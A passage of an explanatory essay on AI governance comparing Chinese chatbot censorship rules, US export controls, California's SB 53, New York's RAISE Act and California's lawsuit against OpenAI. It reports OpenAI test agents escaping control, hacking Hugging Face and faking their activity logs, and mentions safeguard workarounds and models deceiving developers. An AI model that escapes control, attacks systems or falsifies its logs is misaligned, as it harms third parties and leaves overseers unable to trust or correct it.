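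The same study found that American models also refused more often when a request concerned China (23%, compared with none for the foreign democracy), so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause of this sensitivity. The gap in refusal rates between China and the foreign democracy was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because models in Chinese often evaded a request without openly refusing it (23% of answers, compared with 2% in English).

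Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are stricter about political requests than about other harmful ones by a wider margin than American models are. The margins differed by 18 points. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. The evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics as a special case is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are stricter about politics in general.

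The Chinese state can also influence models that it does not regulate by filling the Chinese-language internet with its own material. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study that found signs that American models had learned from Chinese state-coordinated media. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from this media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

### Whether Beijing is aiming for AGI

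The rules for chatbots reveal little about what China's leaders want from the most powerful systems. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that it is a "messy" and still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* notes that local governments began AGI programmes in 2020 and that Xi Jinping urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. It argues that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing frontier research support each other. The Wire China, by contrast, calls the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading, and Brookings describes Chinese companies as taking a different approach from American ones.

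Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret China's enthusiasm for practical uses of AI. Chang, Weber and Chou (2025) found that China supports "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines such as robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If so, spending on factory robots doesn't show whether Beijing cares only about industry or is also pursuing AGI.

Chinese companies also have their own aims. DeepSeek wants to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. China could therefore reach AGI even if its leaders never made it a national target, as long as they let the companies try.

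### Does an autocracy impose safety faster?

China regulated chatbots quickly. The Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they let officials test a model and keep it off the market, a power that many safety advocates in democracies would like their own governments to have. Officials could use this power to find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

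The published standard does not require them to. Its 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. According to Bit Wise, these included models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons. The next draft dropped the passage, and the 31 risks listed in the final version do not include these dangers. Developers must regularly check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but the other tests mostly cover what a chatbot says.

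The timing of the review also limits it, because the standard covers only services that companies offer to the public. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research would not have to file, although in several of the scenarios described earlier, control fails at that stage.

China has been slower to address the wider dangers of AI, and has used weaker instruments. In September 2024 the CAC presented an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has since upgraded. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the original as a "toolbox" of principles and countermeasures rather than a new binding law. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits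 AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). More than three years after the chatbot rules, China had still not passed the broader law.

Competition also slows enforcement. The Georgetown University researchers who translated the 2025 standard wrote that its stricter measures might be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and often replace their models. Autocracy evidently makes fast regulation possible, but the Chinese state has regulated quickly mainly where it had a political reason to extend an existing censorship system.

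### Does it put regime security first?

The approval process supports this second claim. Political content comes first in the list of risks and has the highest minimum number of keywords. The questions that a model must refuse only need to cover political content and discrimination. Bit Wise calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard.

Even so, officials limit their political control, which makes sense if they want AI products to be useful as well as compliant. They accept a model if up to a tenth of its sampled answers contain a listed risk, and they instruct developers to have models answer every question that is not obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content. They also removed a clause from the 2024 document that would have required providers to build only on foundation models already filed with the authorities. Some Chinese readers had taken that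 clause as a ban on foreign models.

Regime security can also give a ruling party reason to take AI safety seriously, because an AI system nobody controls could threaten its hold on power. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind AI laboratories, but it may make it safer for officials to raise the subject.

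Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, gave up some capability for safety when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and Moonshot let anyone download it in November. Hacking is not among the 31 named risks, and it is unclear whether officials had any part in the decision. The case is therefore better evidence that a Chinese company can act on safety than that the Chinese state makes companies do so.

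Both claims are therefore partly right. China's rulers can impose requirements quickly, and so far they have put political ones first. If they came to see losing control of AI as a threat to the Party, they could use the same powers to prevent it, a goal that people everywhere would share.

### National-security control in a democracy

In June 2026 the American government acted faster than Chinese regulators had, imposing export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 launched. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that officials cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic over an apparent way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Many cybersecurity experts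 doubted that the controls were proportionate, since other American and Chinese models could do similar work.

A week before the launch, the White House had published an executive order on advanced AI. It lets the government examine certain new models before any other outside partner sees them. Companies take part voluntarily, at least officially, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI sees this as a quiet shift of decisions about access from open politics into national security. Because the threshold is secret, voters and most legislators cannot easily judge whether it is sensible.

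In *Locked Down* (August 2026), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that state control of AI is coming whether or not anyone plans it. States have long insisted on a monopoly of organised force, and kept it by bringing powerful technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers under their control. Frontier AI now threatens that monopoly because it can carry out serious cyberattacks and may soon help people make new pathogens. Developers can offer only partial reassurance, for example that few users will get round a model's safeguards. Leicht thinks that intelligence officials and alarmed politicians will not accept this, and that elected leaders will drop their commitment to open markets once the danger is visible enough.

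The process Leicht describes begins when officials with no specific legal authority tell developers that they want a part in security decisions. The developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products worry them. Chinese companies respond similarly to unwritten demands from the CAC. In Leicht's account, officials make hurried decisions and often partly reverse them, but the state keeps a little more control each time. He does not attribute this to malice.

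His boldest claim is that this control could last. Governments failed to contain the printing press and, later, strong encryption, but AI depends on expensive data centres and specialised chips that a state can monitor. A government that controlled the best AI could also use it to watch for rival projects and stay ahead of them.

Events in 2026 support the first part of this argument better than the second. The government did intervene, but it let Fable 5 return after Anthropic explained how its filters worked, and a successor was on general sale by November. Because the best open-weight model is Chinese and only months behind, the US government can restrict an American model but cannot stop a Beijing company from publishing a comparable one soon afterwards. A lasting lockdown would need much tighter control of chips or the cooperation of other governments.

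The American and Chinese systems now share some methods, including government tests before release, unwritten pressure and rules that outsiders cannot fully see. They still differ in what officials look for, since the American interventions concerned cyberattacks and foreign access, not criticism of the government. They also differ in how a company can object. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts how, in March 2026, a federal court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures in its dispute with Anthropic unlawful and blocked them. DeepSeek or Moonshot could not realistically expect a Chinese court to rule against the CAC in this way.

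A lawsuit helps only when a company knows what the government has done and is willing to fight it. A developer that depends on official goodwill may prefer to comply, and the public may never learn of the dispute. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, but he wants the government to divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between itself and outside bodies, so that no office alone decides who may use the most capable AI.

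## How democratic oversight acts on AI developers

Leicht's plan to divide the state's new powers assumes that the public can influence the offices that hold them. In a democracy this influence usually passes through several stages, and a demand can weaken at each one. People form opinions and vote, legislators write laws, regulators apply them, and courts settle disputes. In 2025 and 2026 public worry about AI produced new disclosure duties, voluntary promises, and a major lawsuit, but neither the United States nor the European Union passed a law limiting how fast companies may make their models more capable.

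### What voters wanted and what they got

An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

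These polls show discontent more clearly than they show a demand. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a pause in research, protection for their job or stricter rules for children's chatbots, and the question does not ask what they would give up to get it. Still, few of these people would have had the following measures in mind:

| Measure | What it demands | Who can enforce it | What had changed by early December 2026 |
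|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary disclosures became duties, but the year's best-known incident fell outside the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Nothing yet |
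| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the largest models; meet stricter rules for high-risk uses | European Commission and national authorities | The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Nobody | Leaders of six companies signed |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Safer testing, and surrender of profits from unlawful conduct | A state court | No ruling yet |

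All five concern how carefully a company works. None sets a maximum speed or requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model. They may slow development indirectly, because careful work can take longer, but the companies still decide by how much. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The next day, President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails".

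Some of the public's discontent reached government through elections. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But candidates also differ on many other issues, so even a large majority who agree on AI can have little effect on who wins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well.

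According to Transformer, the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Politicians may also respond to public alarm before an election. In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a likely presidential candidate in 2028, vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to have a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, he told state agencies to recommend ways to require one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm.

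### How a bill loses force

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and to have outsiders audit their safety practices every year. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed it.

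Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, without the audits or the kill switch. Amendments then weakened it further. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and took companies' risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the weakening followed technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

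California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow this framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

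California's SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Each company writes the rules that the state enforces against it, and can change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The major developers already published such rules voluntarily, and SB 53 added a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking them. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers.

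The law met its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but an event counts only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, leads to death or injury.
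- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

The hack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The reporting criterion on deception came closest to being met, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" deception. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack did not meet the threshold for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access.

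The legislature had anticipated the right danger, since SB 53 names loss of control in its opening findings. But the bill's definitions were too narrow, probably in part because of the amendment that limited some incidents to those causing harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

Voters might not learn about an incident even if it is reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law because publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that does not name the companies. Legislators can learn from it roughly how many incidents occurred, but voters cannot use it to judge a particular developer.

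New York's RAISE Act also changed after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

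The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists the remaining differences between New York's law and California's. New York gives companies less time to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations. Its definition of an incident is much like California's, so the shorter deadline would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the July hack. But New York is also creating an office that can add reporting requirements by regulation, which could let the state require reports of such incidents without passing another law.

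The federal government can also limit state regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. The previous month, 36 state attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Wiener, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), said it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states not to act either.

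Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still says AI regulation belongs at the federal level. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so his position and Trump's together would leave frontier developers with hardly any binding rules.

The European Union started with a much broader law, the AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for a company with tens of billions in revenue is a much larger potential fine than California's.

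The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

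The delay was not simply a failure of oversight, because an elected parliament and national governments approved it, and they can weaken a rule as legitimately as they can pass one. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026, which suggests that legislators can act quickly when a harm is specific and easy to picture.

### Regulators and outside evaluators

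Once a law exists, officials need a way to check whether companies comply. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 responds to a dilemma about timing. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking that evidence, which can then inform stricter rules.

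So far California has relied on developers' word more than it has checked their compliance. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project cannot sue over this because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties.

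California has begun to build a pool of independent AI assessors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

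Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed this up. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the further changes he wants experts to consider. Frontier developers would have to let verifiers work inside their laboratories, outside organisations would check their safety frameworks, and developers would have to report incidents like the July hack. The reporting requirement would close the gap in SB 53, but only if the legislature changes the law.

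Some outsiders already work inside the laboratories, on terms agreed with the companies. After the July hack, OpenAI let in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and another research group. The company limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not assess whether managers should have stopped them sooner.

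Later arrangements go further. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information from their findings and ask them to delay publication. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers. METR's staff depend on an invitation that Anthropic could withdraw, so they cannot substitute for a regulator if the company stops cooperating.

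### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a two-page accord. Under the terms described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment. A separate internal team and then an external auditor should check the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

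The accord is more specific than many voluntary commitments, and it goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since SB 53 does not require an external audit. But it created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, the accord would serve as a first draft, and the companies would find it harder to argue that the measures were unworkable.

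Until then, the public can only shame a company that breaks its promise, and only after learning of the breach. The auditors report to the board, and the accord gives voters no way to see the audit findings.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Without waiting for a new law, an attorney general can ask a court to order a company to change what it does. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July hack and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks.

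Bonta relied on two general laws that are much older than modern AI. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI broke it by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The other covers public nuisances, which are acts that harm a community or a large number of people. He argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

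California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer. The state also wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct, which could cost it much more.

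OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents of their own. Those disclosures don't establish whether OpenAI acted lawfully, and no court has ruled on the question.

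The investigation has produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This count is self-reported and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem remains unknown. Other states are also pressing for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15.

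Lawsuits are slow and usually follow the harm, so they are a poor way to prevent a disaster. They may still influence developers who want to avoid being sued next. In August 2026, before Bonta filed his suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then it faced public criticism, legislative hearings and the prospect of legal action, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

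California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI developers. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital. Half of the investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the total helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI despite this incentive. A legislator deciding whether to restrict the same companies must also consider how much funding the state's schools and hospitals might lose.

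### Asking the public directly

Companies and governments can also ask people what they want from AI without waiting for an election. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask ordinary Americans what they would put in one.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic described an exercise in which about 1,000 people voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Participants were recruited to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Using an online platform called Polis, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, looked for ones with support across groups that tended to vote differently, and rewrote those as principles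 for training.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar model on the company's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

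The public therefore had a small effect on a commercial product. Anthropic kept final control because it set the question, edited the answers and decided which principle to adopt. Participants could suggest how a model should talk to people with disabilities, but had no say over when Anthropic would release its next model or how capable that model would be. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, calls such exercises little more than dressed-up "market research".

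A citizens' assembly can give people more control over a question. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the wider population, and the members hear from experts and debate before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly that included 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and voters repealed the ban in 2018. The assembly influenced the law because elected politicians took up its advice and voters then made a binding decision. An assembly on AI that reported only to a company would lack both the politicians' involvement and the binding public vote.

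### Whether voters agreed to AGI

Lazar and Pascal think that better consultation would still leave the public out of the most important decision, which is whether to build AGI. They argue that people in a democracy should decide together on matters that will profoundly affect everyone, as AGI would, but a few people at a few companies have chosen to pursue it. They say safety rules cannot make up for this, because the rules govern how companies build AGI, not whether they build it. Public input cannot either, because whoever asks for it decides which questions are up for discussion.

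They give human cloning as an example of a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also worry that if AGI worked as intended and governed better than people do, voters and officials might gradually let it set their priorities as well as carry them out, and so give up self-government without deciding to.

Lovely goes further, writing that "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He doubts that any country's people would vote to build a technology designed to replace their labour. The polls give this some support but do not establish it. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still want it to cure diseases, and AP-NORC's question about speed did not offer a ban as an answer.

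Democracies have, to some extent, chosen to allow AI development. They normally let people build what the law does not forbid, and an elected American president has publicly refused to limit AI. Voters can hold his party responsible for that. But this is a weak form of consent, because many voters did not know what the companies were trying to build, and a later election may not be able to undo the results. For most inventions, a society can allow the product first and correct mistakes afterwards. Requiring permission first makes sense when a mistake could be irreversible, and many AI developers say AGI could be such a case.

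Developers commonly reply that legislatures are too slow. In a February 2026 interview that Lovely quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do it today "because the legislative process is so slow". He added that this was also a reason to be careful about AI regulation. There is some evidence for his view. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it, and American models have improved greatly since it passed.

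The slowness of legislatures is a better argument against having them write detailed technical rules than against having them decide whether developers should proceed. A legislature could require developers to wait for its approval, in which case its slowness would delay the companies instead of the public. Governments can also act quickly when they think the danger is great enough, as the US government did when it restricted Fable 5.

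In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that laws written too early can miss the main risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules. Under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the company's compliance work could go to things that turned out to matter little, while serious risks were missing from the list.

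Legislators wrote SB 53's definition in 2025, and by the following summer it was out of date and did not cover the July hack. This seems to support him, but ignorance was probably not the main cause, because the definition had been broader before the amendments. Expertise also matters more for some decisions than for others. Engineers are better placed than voters to say whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority on whether people should accept that risk in return for faster medical progress, or whether people want machines to do most of their work.

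In the same essay, Amodei concludes that the dangers are now clear enough to justify binding rules. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. It could not use this power for other purposes, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei compares the system to aircraft regulation and says stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material.

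This would let public officials keep a dangerous model off the market, a power over American developers that no current law clearly gives them. It would not have stopped the July hack, which happened during internal testing, though OpenAI would have had to report it promptly. It also answers only part of Lazar and Pascal's objection, because a company whose models passed the tests could still pursue AGI without asking anyone whether they wanted it.

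Developers can also point to foreign competition. If American voters rejected AGI, Chinese companies, which are only months behind, might build it anyway. Wiener wants companies to slow down but has not called for a complete pause, and he notes that anyone can already download powerful models developed overseas. One democracy's refusal might therefore only change who builds AGI first, unless other countries agreed to stop as well.

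Competition with China is a serious reason for voters to hesitate before slowing AI development, and it might lead them to let development continue. But it does not explain why a company should make that decision for them. A legislature can also take China into account, and it can negotiate with other governments with more authority than a company has.

Amodei agrees that neither one company nor one government should have sole control. In a television interview in September 2026, also quoted by Lovely, he said he would prefer some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments, and that setting it up would be "the work of years". He also thinks AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, companies could build such AI before governments are ready to make joint decisions about it.

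## Which regimes notice and correct mistakes

In 2026, democratic governments acted on AI mostly after something had gone wrong. That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because people who build a new technology make mistakes under every kind of government. A regime's record therefore depends partly on how quickly someone who can fix a mistake learns of it.

In a liberal democracy, bad news can take several routes. An engineer whose manager ignores a warning can go to a regulator, a journalist or an opposition politician who would benefit from embarrassing the government. A victim can sue, and a court can make a company hand over documents. An autocracy narrows or closes most of these routes. A local official who reports a disaster may lose their job, and so may an editor who prints the report. The argument holds even if democratic leaders are no wiser or more honest than autocrats,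 as long as they cannot stop everyone else from talking.

### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and about half the reactor's core melted. The plant's owner played down the danger at first, but reporters and state officials soon questioned its account in public. President Carter appointed an independent commission, which published its findings seven months after the accident and criticised the owner, the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator. The regulator then demanded better training for operators, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons from accidents and near misses.

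On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That August, Soviet officials told foreign experts that the plant's operators were mainly to blame. But the design was also at fault, because in some conditions the control rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, who had accepted the Soviet account, put much more of the blame on the design in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

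The contrast is weaker before the accidents. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. American institutions also failed to pass on bad news, and did much better only once the accident was public. Secrecy did not cause most of the difference in harm either, since Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and Chernobyl did not. The Soviet government also modified its other reactors of the same type after the disaster.

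Both countries were still able to learn from their accidents. If a mistake with AI were irreversible, even accurate reporting by a free press would come too late to correct it. Democracies therefore have the greatest advantage with mistakes that start small or give some warning.

### Why an autocrat hears less

Autocrats censor to keep unhappy citizens from finding one another, but this conflicts with their need to know how unhappy citizens are. A regime that misjudges this can fall suddenly, as East Germany's did. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains that some regimes therefore run opinion polls that only officials can see, or set up petition systems, to learn what people think without letting them learn what others think.

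The ruler's own staff are a further obstacle. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, where a ruler must choose between a competent minister and a loyal one. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A ruler appoints a minister, and rivals later invite the minister to join a plot.
2. The minister compares the reward for joining a successful plot with the punishment for joining a failed one.
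3. A competent minister can tell a strong plot from a weak one, and an incompetent minister cannot.
4. The competent minister therefore joins the plots that are most likely to succeed, while the incompetent one stays loyal out of uncertainty.
5. A ruler who fears for their life picks the less able minister and accepts worse government.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plots are strong and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. For a minister, joining a successful plot is worth 100, joining a failed one is worth −100, and staying loyal is worth 30. A minister who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones sees a 50% chance of success, so joining is worth 0 on average and the minister stays loyal. A competent minister, who can recognize a strong plot, expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from joining it, and joins.

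The ruler could promise the minister more for staying loyal, but the minister has to trust the ruler to keep the promise. An elected leader has less to fear from able colleagues, because elected leaders who lose office normally keep their life, liberty and property. But a president who expects to go to prison after losing an election also has a reason to prefer loyal officials to able ones.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", useful for seeing how something works but not for precise forecasts. A later model, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, extends it into a cycle. Repression makes the regime safer for now, but it also makes losing power worse for the ruler. The ruler then values loyalty more, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Even a calculating dictator in a regime with well-developed institutions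 can end up in an information bubble this way. The historian Ruth Ben-Ghiat wrote in The New York Times (2026) that such leaders often respond to failure by taking greater risks.

### Evidence from growth and innovation

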